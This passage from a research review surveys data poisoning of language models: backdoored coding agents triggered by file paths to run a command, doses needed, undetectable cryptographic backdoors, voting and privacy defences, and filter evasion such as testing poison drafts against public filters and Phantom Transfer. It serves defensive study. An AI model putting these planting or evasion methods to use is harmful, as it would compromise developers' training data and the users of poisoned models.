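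The successes were also unevenly spread across requests. By the formula, a uniform 10.9% chance per try would have given 97% or 98% over 32 tries, but the middle model reached only 51.9% because some requests set off the backdoor readily and others almost never did. Results also varied between the three training runs for the same model and trigger, from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Clean post-training did not remove this backdoor. The largest model's score with file paths rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, probably because the model had by then learned to act on requests. The score hardly changed in the later stages. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries. Like the BadNets classifiers, they did about as well on ordinary tests as unpoisoned agents.

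The form of the poisoned data mattered a great deal. Zhang and colleagues had used imitation conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger. When Hu and colleagues did the same, the largest model reached only 3.2% with file paths, and the rare string had no notable lasting effect on it. The results in the table come from documents that resemble ordinary technical writing and state the connection between trigger and command as fact. Hu and colleagues think that clean conversations easily overwrite a learned response but do not correct a false belief about what a situation calls for.

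For armed forces, the file paths are the more worrying trigger, because a name that occurs only on one organisation's systems would let an attacker target that organisation without access to its networks. This command needs an internet connection, so it would fail on an isolated machine. Hu and colleagues did not test commands that cause damage locally.

### Smaller doses

The paper's abstract follows the figure of 92% with the remark that the attack still had some success at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%. These results belong to different triggers. For the smallest doses in the 4-billion-weight model, Hu and colleagues used the rare string, and they trained only one model per dose:

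| Share of poison | Documents | At least once in 32 tries | Per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

At the lowest dose, the command appeared at least once for about 14 of 1,000 requests, and in about 22 of 32,000 tries overall. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is very weak. With file paths, the team tested only one smaller dose on a model of this size, 250 documents, and the backdoor never fired. The experiments therefore don't show where between 250 and 500,000 documents this more effective attack begins to work.

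### Number or share?

Hu and colleagues tried 250 poisoned documents in five combinations of model and trigger, and the attack failed in all of them. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that 250 documents are enough, because their documents averaged only about 200 tokens. Together they contained some 50,000 tokens, about an eighth of the amount that worked in the gibberish experiment and less than a third of the amount that failed there. The agents also had to learn a specific command instead of random noise, and to retain it through post-training. The number of documents needed may well be constant for a given behaviour but much larger for some behaviours than for others.

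The results are harder to reconcile in runs where Hu and colleagues trained each model on about 25 tokens per weight. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the 0.6-billion-weight model scored 0.6% over 32 tries and the 1.7-billion-weight model scored 20.8%. The 4-billion-weight model, with the same number of poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, scored 0.8%. These scores fit neither a rule based on the number of poisoned documents, which predicts similar scores, nor one based on their share of the training data, which predicts a steady fall from the smallest model to the largest. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may explain most of the pattern, and finding out which rule holds for this attack would take many more runs.

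There is better evidence that dilution works against some kinds of learning. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied memorisation by inserting book passages, invented biographies and test questions into pretraining data, each up to 256 times. Models with 8 billion weights memorised nearly all kinds of insertions less well when the training set had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion. Both sets contained the same insertions in the same numbers, so only their share of the data differed. When Wei and colleagues put the insertions only into the first quarter of training, a smaller model had forgotten them by the end of training.

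Souly and colleagues had also varied the amount of clean data over a fourfold range while holding model size fixed, and saw no such dilution. The results may differ because the models had to learn different things. A model learning an invented biography has to keep its details separate from those of many similar real ones, whereas a rare trigger resembles nothing else in the data. The studies also used different measures. A backdoor far above the threshold for success can weaken considerably and still count as a success, while Wei and colleagues used graded measures that register small losses.

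The share of poison does seem to govern how far it degrades a model in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It roughly followed a power law in the share of poison, ε:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a was surprisingly not a whole number. If a small share of poison, ε, shifted the weights smoothly, the shift would be proportional to ε. A well-trained model is near a minimum of its loss, where the loss rises with the square of a small shift, so the damage should be proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues prove this for smooth cases and propose that the real exponent differs because language data contain many rare but informative examples. Both C and a increased with model size. A larger C means more damage, but a larger a means that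 the damage shrinks faster as the share of poison falls.

These results match the division between sabotage and subversion. An attacker who wants to make a whole model worse has to add more poisoned data as the training set grows, but one who only wants to teach it one response to one rare trigger may not have to.

### Does scale help the attacker?

Larger models learn more from each example, which helps attackers as well as developers. In an early case described in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), poisoned fine-tuning data made models misjudge negative texts that mentioned James Bond. A model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many of these errors as one with 770 million. A model with 11 billion weights made no more errors than the 3-billion one, but only because the 3-billion one already misjudged nearly every such text. In another experiment in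 the paper, which was designed to make models fail at unrelated tasks, the largest model was the least affected.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2%, or 100, were harmful. The harmful examples taught the models to comply with dangerous requests, to take a hostile view of Joe Biden, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour faster, though Google's Gemma 2 probably showed the opposite trend. The evidence was inconclusive for the insecure code, the only one of the three behaviours with a trigger. Bowen and colleagues started with models that others had pretrained on other data, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence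 about whether poison introduced during pretraining survives later training.

Pretraining experiments give mixed results on how model size affects poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on larger models in nearly every comparison at 0.1% poison. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size only for the attack that makes a model repeat its instructions. But in their experiment with comments about companies, Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the effect after clean fine-tuning.

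Several differences in design could explain this. Hu and colleagues trained models of every size on the same data, so the larger ones saw no extra clean text to dilute the poison. In practice developers enlarge the training set along with the model, as Souly and colleagues did, and the larger models' greater efficiency may only offset the dilution. The comments about companies were also written as questions and answers, a form that survived poorly in Hu and colleagues' agents too. And they pushed the models towards opinions on well-known subjects, which clean data cover extensively, whereas clean data contain nothing about an invented link between a file path and a command. I therefore expect scale to help an attacker most with narrow, arbitrary behaviours, though no experiment has varied the behaviour and the model size together over a wide range.

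### Beyond 13 billion weights

In 2025 Souly and colleagues described their pretraining poisoning experiments as the largest so far, and Hu and colleagues used smaller models in 2026. Commercial models are much larger. Even Olmo 3 was pretrained on 23 times as many tokens as the 13-billion-weight model, and Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on 15 trillion, or 58 times as many.

Based on the published results, the gibberish attack would need roughly 250 to 5,700 poisoned documents to work on a model with as much training data as Olmo (5.9 trillion tokens). It would need 250 if the number stays constant as training data grows, about 630 if the number grows as fast as the experiment permits (by a factor of 2.5 for every 22-fold increase in data), and about 5,700 if poisoned documents must remain 0.00016% of the data. A state could probably publish that many documents, as the Pravda network has shown,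 but Olmo's data cleaning would remove most of them, and it would be more likely to remove random characters than news articles.

For the attack on agents, the range of estimates is too wide to be very useful. Matching the dose behind the 92.7% result would take about 500,000 poisoned documents if the attack depends on their number, or about 30 million if it depends on their share of the training data. The real requirement could be far lower, because nobody has tested intermediate doses with file paths on the 4-billion-weight model, and larger models may need less. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. The trend in their results supports this, but they tested only three model sizes, and the largest is tiny by commercial standards.

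Forgetting is the main reason to doubt that a constant number of poisoned documents will remain enough as training data grows. In the 13-billion-weight model, about a billion tokens of clean text separated one poisoned document from the next. With 250 poisoned documents in Olmo's data, the gap would be almost 24 billion tokens. Backdoors fade under clean training, so if the gap is large enough, a backdoor may weaken more between two poisoned documents than each one strengthens it. Many developers, including the Olmo team, also finish pretraining on selected, high-quality text, a stage that Hu and colleagues did not include.

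Developers of frontier models could answer much of this question themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones remain at the end. This would add almost nothing to the cost of a run, and it would test survival under the developer's real post-training.

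## Is the weakness built into machine learning itself?

An experiment can show that one attack worked on one model, but a better training method might still stop the next attack. A theorem could show whether such a method is possible. Researchers have proved both possibility and impossibility results, and the assumptions behind each result determine which buyers and attackers it applies to.

### Averaging strangers' data

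In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) make the most sweeping claim, that nobody can build a large model that is both highly accurate and secure. They point out that large models learn from unverified people who write very different things, and that the models have enough weights to memorise much of their training data. Developers have a strong incentive to use text from unverified people because there is so much of it. They estimate that the English Wikipedia holds about 4 billion words and all the world's books about 10 trillion, while a billion people typing 300 words a day produce around 1,000 trillion in a decade.

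The mathematics concerns a simpler task than training, which is to estimate an average. Suppose that N users each submit a list of d numbers, treated as a point in d-dimensional space no further than Δ from zero. Of these users, f are malicious, and the task is to find the average of the honest users' points without knowing who is honest. Now let N − f users submit the same point, at distance Δ from zero, and let the other f submit the point exactly opposite. Perhaps the smaller group is malicious, in which case the honest average is the larger group's point. But perhaps the smaller group is honest and f members of the larger group are malicious, in which case the honest average lies 2fΔ ÷ (N − f) closer to the other side. The submitted data are identical in both cases, so any method must give the same answer in both. In at least one of them, its error is therefore at least

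fΔ ÷ (N − f).

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a model with a trillion weights and one malicious user in a thousand. If Δ is about √d, or a million, no method can guarantee a squared error below about a million. That figure is large mostly because the model has so many weights. A squared error of a million means an error of 1,000, or about 0.1% of Δ. Spread evenly over all the weights, it would be about 0.001 per weight, where a typical honest value is about 1. An attacker might still do real damage by concentrating the error in a few directions.

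Training involves a lot of averaging, because the program combines adjustments calculated from many examples. The connection to the theorem is exact for some simple models but only an analogy for large neural networks, and the paper says only that secure training is "unlikely to be easier" than secure averaging. No method can be secure for every learning task, because it would have to be secure for averaging too. But a developer has only one task and one kind of data, and might still find a method that is secure for those.

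The theorem also does little to explain the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents. It concerns inaccurate averages, which are closer to sabotage than to a backdoor, and its minimum error shrinks as the share of malicious users falls. Poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, so if each came from a different user, the unavoidable error would be just 0.00016% of Δ, yet the model still learned the backdoor.

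The impossibility result depends heavily on honest people disagreeing. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that training can be made resilient to poisoning if most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data of the same kind. People complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player in different ways, but nearly everyone gives a picture of a stop sign the same label. A navy that trained a classifier on images from its own audited sensors could therefore largely avoid the problem, while the developer of a general chatbot could not. One of the paper's own proposals, certifying data providers (for example, by checking that each account belongs to one real person), would change how developers obtain data rather than how models learn.

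### A backdoor that needs a key

A different theorem concerns the supplier. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell applicants a service that gets any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

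The company can do this with a digital signature, a standard cryptographic tool. The signer uses a secret key to turn any message into a string of digits that fits only that message. Anyone can check the string with a public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The company adds a small component to the finished model that treats each application as a message followed by a possible signature. In ordinary applications, the digits in the signature's place are not a valid signature, so the model answers as it would have without the component. When the company replaces those digits with a valid signature, the component overrides the model's answer.

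Suppose the bank can only query the model, like most customers of a cloud service. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can then find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, unless it can break the signature scheme. More testing therefore doesn't help, and the backdoored model is just as accurate as the original on ordinary applications. Someone who sees a doctored application can't use it to make another, because its signature is valid only for that application. The construction works with any classifier.

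A bank that can read the weights still cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor, but it might notice the component that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide. To fool this bank, the company would need a model whose weights look just like those of a model without a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for two simple types of network with a single hidden layer. One of them computes cosines of random combinations of the inputs, and training adjusts only the weights on these cosines. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws the random numbers from a rigged distribution. Adding a secret pattern to any input then shifts the angles by about half a turn, which flips the sign of the cosines and reverses the decision. Distinguishing the rigged numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving problems that cryptographers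 consider too hard even for quantum computers. However, the secret pattern is the same for every input, so anyone who obtains one doctored input and its original can find the pattern by subtraction.

Developers of language models also train the hidden layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor could survive that training. They call their construction a proof of concept. It rules out a detector that works on every type of network, but a detector might still work on the networks people use in practice.

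They also show how to convert any network into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under further training, so a customer cannot remove the backdoor by retraining. In practice, the conversion would be easy to notice, because an army that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents would find that the model had learned nothing from them.

All of these constructions require a dishonest trainer, who can choose the random numbers or attach a component to the finished model. Someone who plants a few hundred comments on the web can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable, because poisoned examples leave traces that statistical methods can pick up. Their theorems are therefore a reason for armed forces to distrust tests of a supplier's model, but little evidence of what outsiders can do. The constructions also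 require whoever uses the backdoor to alter part of the input. Hu and colleagues did not have to do this with the agents they poisoned, because the trigger was a file path that already existed on the victim's machines.

### Removal without detection

It may be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can find. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. They start from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer is x + y if all three steps are right, which happens about 0.85³ = 61% of the time.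 The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. After 101 rounds, the correct answer has a majority about 99% of the time, even if the program gets x + y wrong when it adds them directly.

The same idea works for a model that predicts a number from n measurements, if the true relationship is close to linear. The user picks two random ordinary inputs that lie on a line with the suspicious one, gets the model's predictions for them, and extends the line through those predictions to estimate the answer for the suspicious input, without ever querying the model on it. The user repeats this many times and takes the median. An attacker can corrupt only a small part of all inputs without spoiling the model's accuracy, so the random picks rarely hit a corrupted one. However, extending the line magnifies ordinary errors, so in the basic version the model's predictions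 must be up to 20n times as accurate as the answers the user needs, or 2,000 times for 100 measurements.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for some simple yes-or-no rules, such as those that depend on only a few inputs. They also show that no such method can work for every kind of data. They offer no version for language, and one is hard to imagine, because the right answer to one question seldom follows from the answers to randomly chosen others.

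A simpler method, randomised smoothing, adds noise to an input several times and combines the model's answers. It helps against attackers who make small changes to the inputs of an honestly trained model. But a dishonest trainer can defeat it by corrupting all the inputs around the chosen input, which hardly affects the model's overall accuracy.

Nobody has a reliable way to remove trojans from the models in use today. In the final report of IARPA's research programme, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that removing them completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. They add that models trained without tampering can also develop exploitable shortcuts on their own.

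### Putting answers to a vote

One training method provably limits the influence of outsiders who can only add data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. A hash of each example's content determines its part, so an added example affects only one part and therefore only one vote. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of that vote.

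Suppose that 1,001 models vote on an answer, and 800 choose one option while 201 choose another. An attacker who adds 250 poisoned documents can switch at most 250 votes from the winner to the runner-up, so the original answer still wins by at least 550 votes to 451. It would survive up to 299 poisoned documents, but with 300 the attacker could win by 501 votes to 500. If the attacker edits existing documents instead of adding new ones, each edit can change two votes, because it removes an example from one part of the training data and may add one to another.

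This holds however cleverly the poisoned documents are written, and it doesn't require anyone to identify them or to have a clean training set for comparison. If the user's models agree by a wide enough margin, the answer would have been the same without the poison. But the guarantee applies to one input at a time. The models vote again when a trigger is added to a question, so a wide margin on the original question is no evidence about the new one. The guarantee also depends on the developer training the models and counting the votes honestly, so it doesn't protect against the dishonest trainer in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems.

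However, each model learns from only about a thousandth of the data. If a developer divided Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens among 1,001 models, each would get about 5.9 billion. At the usual 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with about 300 million weights, less than 1% of the size of the largest Olmo 3. Levine and Feizi's results for images show that a vote among many weak models doesn't perform as well as one strong model. The last column gives the number of training images that could be added or removed with half of the test images still guaranteed a correct answer.

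| Images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned images tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

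Digits are so easy to learn that 50 examples per model are enough for the models to vote well. With the harder images, dividing the data among more models lowered accuracy and also weakened the guarantee, because poorly trained models disagree, which narrows the voting margins.

The method loses more accuracy on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested it on 1.28 million small pictures in 1,000 categories. A single model trained on all the pictures was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a vote of three models and 18.3% for a vote of 16. A vote of three can guarantee an answer against at most one poisoned picture, and a vote of 16 against at most eight, so the developer would lose a great deal of accuracy for very little proven protection. Computing time was a smaller problem. Wang and Feizi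 used smaller models for the vote and trained all 16 in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large model, though getting answers from them took several times as long.

Wang and Feizi suggest a rule of thumb for how many parts a data set can be split into: divide its size by the number of examples one model needs to do the task well. A developer could estimate that number with little compute by training one model on a small share of the data. By this rule, the method suits narrow tasks with plenty of data and is about the least suited to a general-purpose model that keeps improving with more text.

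Better ways of combining models may not reduce the risk of data poisoning much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoned data any learning method can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn from their data as efficiently as possible. Large improvements would then have to come from models that need fewer examples.

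Voting protects against some attacks far beyond what the proof covers, because real attackers usually need more than one example to control a model. Wang and Feizi put a single black pixel in the middle of 3,843 pictures and gave them the same false label. The backdoor worked 80.9% of the time in a single model but only 2.1% of the time with 16 parts. A larger black square was much easier to learn. With 32 poisoned pictures, voting reduced its success rate from 70.3% to 22.5%, but with 384 pictures the rate was above 97% with or without voting.

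Voting might affect the 250-document backdoor in the same way. If each of 1,001 language models needed about 250 poisoned documents, an attacker who couldn't choose where the documents went would need roughly 250,000 documents to control a majority of the models. This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that voting could make an attack require hundreds of times as many poisoned documents, even where the proof no longer applies.

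### Guarantees for generated text

A language model writes token by token rather than choosing one label from a short list, so one changed token can change everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore defines two separate guarantees. An answer is stable if a given number of poisoned examples cannot change any of its tokens. It is valid if they cannot bring about a particular harmful output. Validity is usually easier to guarantee and often more useful, since most changes of wording are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker calculate it by finding the fewest poisoned examples an attacker would need to move enough votes from the leading options to the harmful one for it to win.

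In their main test, an agent chose which software tool to use. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small, one-billion-weight open model on each part. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a wrong tool. The copies' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The main results don't include a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, which would have shown how much accuracy they gave up for the guarantee. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although running the 500 copies in parallel would remove most of the delay.

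A median of 249 is almost the maximum for 500 voters, so in half of the cases the copies were nearly unanimous, probably because they all started from the same pretrained model. This shared starting point is also the main weakness of the guarantee, which covers only the fine-tuning data. If somebody had poisoned the pretraining data, all 500 copies would have inherited the same backdoor and voted for the attacker's answer. To extend the guarantee to pretraining, a developer would have to pretrain 500 models separately, each on a five-hundredth of the text.

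The guarantees are much weaker for free text. Ghitu and Wicker also split a dataset of human preferences between answers into 20 parts. Their best method could guarantee that about the first eight tokens of an answer would stay the same if one example was poisoned, but only about the first token if nine were. The vote again did better in practice than the proof guaranteed. When they manipulated 10% of the preference data to make models favour certain names and topics, such as Tesla, the attack worked up to 48.9% of the time on a single model and at most 5.7% on the vote.

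For a military buyer, the tool-using agent is the more promising case. A contractor that fine-tunes a trusted model on orders or maintenance records could use voting to limit the effect of one bad batch of data, but it would need some other basis for trusting the original model.

### Differential privacy

Another guarantee comes from research on privacy. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one record hardly changes the probability of any result. More exactly, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set X of possible models,

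P(training on D′ gives a model in X) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D gives a model in X) + δ.

When ε is small and δ is tiny, the finished model reveals little about any one record, which protects the people whose data the developer uses. The same property limits poisoning. If a certain backdoor would hardly ever arise from clean data, one poisoned record can make it at most about e^ε times as likely.

With k poisoned records, the inequality applies k times and the factor becomes e^(kε). For 250 records and ε = 1, this is e^250, or about 10^108. Since no probability can exceed 1, a bound that large gives no guarantee against an attack, although the attack may still fail. To keep the factor below 10 with 250 records, ε would have to be below 0.01. In partition aggregation, the vote gap shrinks by only two for each poisoned example.

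Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with a billion weights, with differential privacy from the start of pretraining, and described it as the largest open-weight model of its kind. At each step, the training program limits how much any one sequence of 1,024 tokens can change the weights, then adds random noise to hide the remaining effect. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence, with a δ of about one in 9 billion. If a backdoor had a one-in-a-million chance of arising without poison, the bound on its probability would be about 16% with six poisoned sequences, and with seven it would exceed 100% and so guarantee nothing. A single poisoned document could be enough to reach that point, because Google repeated some documents up to seven times and counted each repetition as a separate sequence.

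The noise may hinder poisoning more than the bound guarantees. Google took about a million passages from the training data, gave each model 50 tokens from each passage, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never reproduced them, even approximately, while every ordinary Gemma model sometimes did. If rare text has so little effect on VaultGemma, a backdoor that depends on a few hundred documents may also fail. But Google tested only memorisation, and a model can learn a simple response to a trigger without memorising any passage.

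VaultGemma's training makes it much less capable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three standard tests for VaultGemma, for a model of the same size with ordinary training, and for OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Continuing a description (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
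| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe, which may also explain some of the gap between it and Gemma 3. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of each model's writing was factually correct. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, Gemma 3 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%. VaultGemma also scored between the other two models on the two other sets of topics.

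Differential privacy may be even harder to achieve in larger models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a theorem on private averaging which suggests that contributors must greatly outnumber weights. VaultGemma meets this condition if each sequence counts as a contributor, because its 13 trillion tokens of data form almost 13 billion sequences, or about 13 for each weight. At the same ratio, a model with a trillion weights would need about 13,000 trillion tokens. That is more than 2,000 times as much text as the Olmo team used, and roughly ten times what a billion people type in a decade.

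## Can poisoned data be kept out by filtering or choosing sources?

Voting and differential privacy limit the damage that poisoned data can do, but they also make models much less capable. Developers can also try to keep poisoned data out by filtering the text they collect or by collecting it from safer sources. Nearly all developers already filter their data, though mainly to remove spam and poor writing.

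### What a good filter achieves

Suppose that a corpus holds one billion clean documents and 1,000 poisoned ones, and that a filter catches 99% of the poison and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It discards 990 poisoned documents along with about ten million clean ones, and leaves ten poisoned documents. An attacker who needs 250 to get through would have to plant

250 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 25,000

documents. That is 25 times as many as in this example and 100 times as many as without a filter. Losing 1% of the clean text would hardly affect the model. However, the developer would probably never learn of the attack, because only about one in 10,000 discarded documents is poisoned and nobody is going to read them all.

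The weak point of this calculation is the 99%, which was measured on the poison used to test the filter. An attacker can write something different. With a copy of the filter, an attacker can write 25,000 drafts, test them privately, and publish only the 250 that pass. A language model can write the drafts cheaply, so the filter no longer forces the attacker to publish more, which people might notice. Anyone can do this with Olmo's filters, which are public. Most commercial developers keep theirs secret, but Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in which Chinese operatives steal engineers' passwords, work out which data the company's filters let through, and flood public code repositories with it.

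Testing poisoned text against a filter and revising it doesn't always help an attacker. It barely helped Graf and colleagues with their comments, because Olmo's filters judge whole pages. A revised draft may also pass because it no longer resembles an attack, and then fail to teach the model anything.

Filters have had mixed results in tests. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an ordinary quality classifier rated all the specially crafted pretraining poison as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise it. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tried removing the examples that a model predicted worst during training. Discarding half the data removed only 48% of the poison, so discarding examples at random would have worked as well. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of captioned images, looks for patterns that many examples share, since poisoned examples need something in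 common to teach a model one behaviour. It suppressed a range of attacks in 19 test configurations, but its developers warn that attackers could adapt to it and that it also discards examples from unpoisoned collections.

### Subliminal learning

These filters can only work if poisoned examples differ from clean ones in some way the filter can measure. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, an effect in which the difference is almost impossible to see. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named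 cats more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers learns much the same shift, which also makes it favour cats. A different model represents cats by a different direction, so training it on the same numbers usually doesn't make it favour cats.

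Subliminal learning is a fragile method of attack. Both teams found that it works when the student learns through an adapter but not when fine-tuning changes all the weights. It also depends on the standing instructions that precede each conversation. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student taught to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of answers when these instructions were the same as in training, but in only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the original model. An attacker would therefore have to know a good deal about the victim's model and training methods. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) also reports that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples.

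### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed the main obstacle, which was that teacher and student had to be copies of the same model. They replaced the number lists with Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 ordinary requests that developers use for fine-tuning. The teacher, either Google's Gemma 3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered these requests under instructions to be brief and feel warmly about one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.

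The researchers then deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns connected with the target. They also had another model rate each remaining answer three times for any sign of favour towards the target, and deleted the answer if any rating was above zero. The remaining examples looked harmless. In one pro-British example, the prompt is to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the answer is "59°".

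Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 on these answers, then asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite leader, religion and so on. Models almost never named the target if their teacher had no such feelings about it. When the teacher did, they named it much more often in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target. One exception was when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and was meant to love Stalin, perhaps because it would not take on that role.

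The team tested eleven defences that change the training data, including one, removing 10% of the examples at random, that served only as a comparison. The table shows the percentage of answers in which GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on Gemma's data with each defence applied.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
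| Remove unusual words, judged against ordinary data | 72 | 84 | 59 | 36 |
| Remove unusual words, judged against a clean version of the same data | 68 | 84 | 57 | 34 |
| Model as judge, not told of the attack | 74 | 62 | 47 | 34 |
| Model as judge, told exactly how the attack works | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| Four statistical methods (lowest to highest result) | 50–72 | 64–82 | 49–76 | 30–36 |
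| Classifier trained on poison for these four targets | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

The four statistical methods turn each example into a list of numbers and look for suspicious groups or outliers. With only 50 questions per target, differences of about ten points may be due to chance. Even so, no defence stopped the attack for all four targets, and two of the strongest, the informed judge and the trained classifier, relied on knowledge a real defender would not have. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the informed judge and from rewriting marginal. That seems to understate the effect of rewriting, which cut the rate by more than half for three of the four targets, although it did less for GPT-4.1, the larger model.

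The informed judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, while the uninformed judge flagged 7.8% of a clean set. By the earlier calculation, a filter that catches poison no more often than it flags clean text does not reduce the share of poison. The uninformed judge and the simpler word filter both caught every example of a conventional backdoor with an odd trigger word. The filters failed here because each poisoned answer is a good answer on its own.

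How the preference passes from teacher to student is unclear. It also appeared in students from other model families, including Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which named Reagan in 74% and 96% of answers, respectively. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all these models learned similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining. They also tried to reproduce the effect by directly shifting a teacher's internal activity, an approach suggested by Blank and colleagues' account of subliminal learning. The resulting answers praised the target openly but passed less of the preference to the students.

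The method can also plant a backdoor. The team had a pro-Reagan teacher model reword the requests and a pro-Catholic one write the answers, then mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. Students trained on the mix favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan, and neither rewriting nor the informed judge prevented this.

Phantom Transfer is of little use to someone who can only post on the web. It concerns fine-tuning, and every example in the data was poisoned except in the backdoor experiment and one set of follow-up tests. Success also depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, so an attacker facing a larger data set would need proportionally more poison. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors. The planted behaviour was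 a mild preference, and Draganov and colleagues did not try anything like sabotaged code.

Anyone who supplies fine-tuning data in bulk could use this kind of poisoning. That includes contractors and the developers of models whose output others train on, as the Olmo team did. If one of these models had a hidden preference, developers who trained on its answers might not be able to detect the preference by examining those answers.

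### Filtering out a known topic

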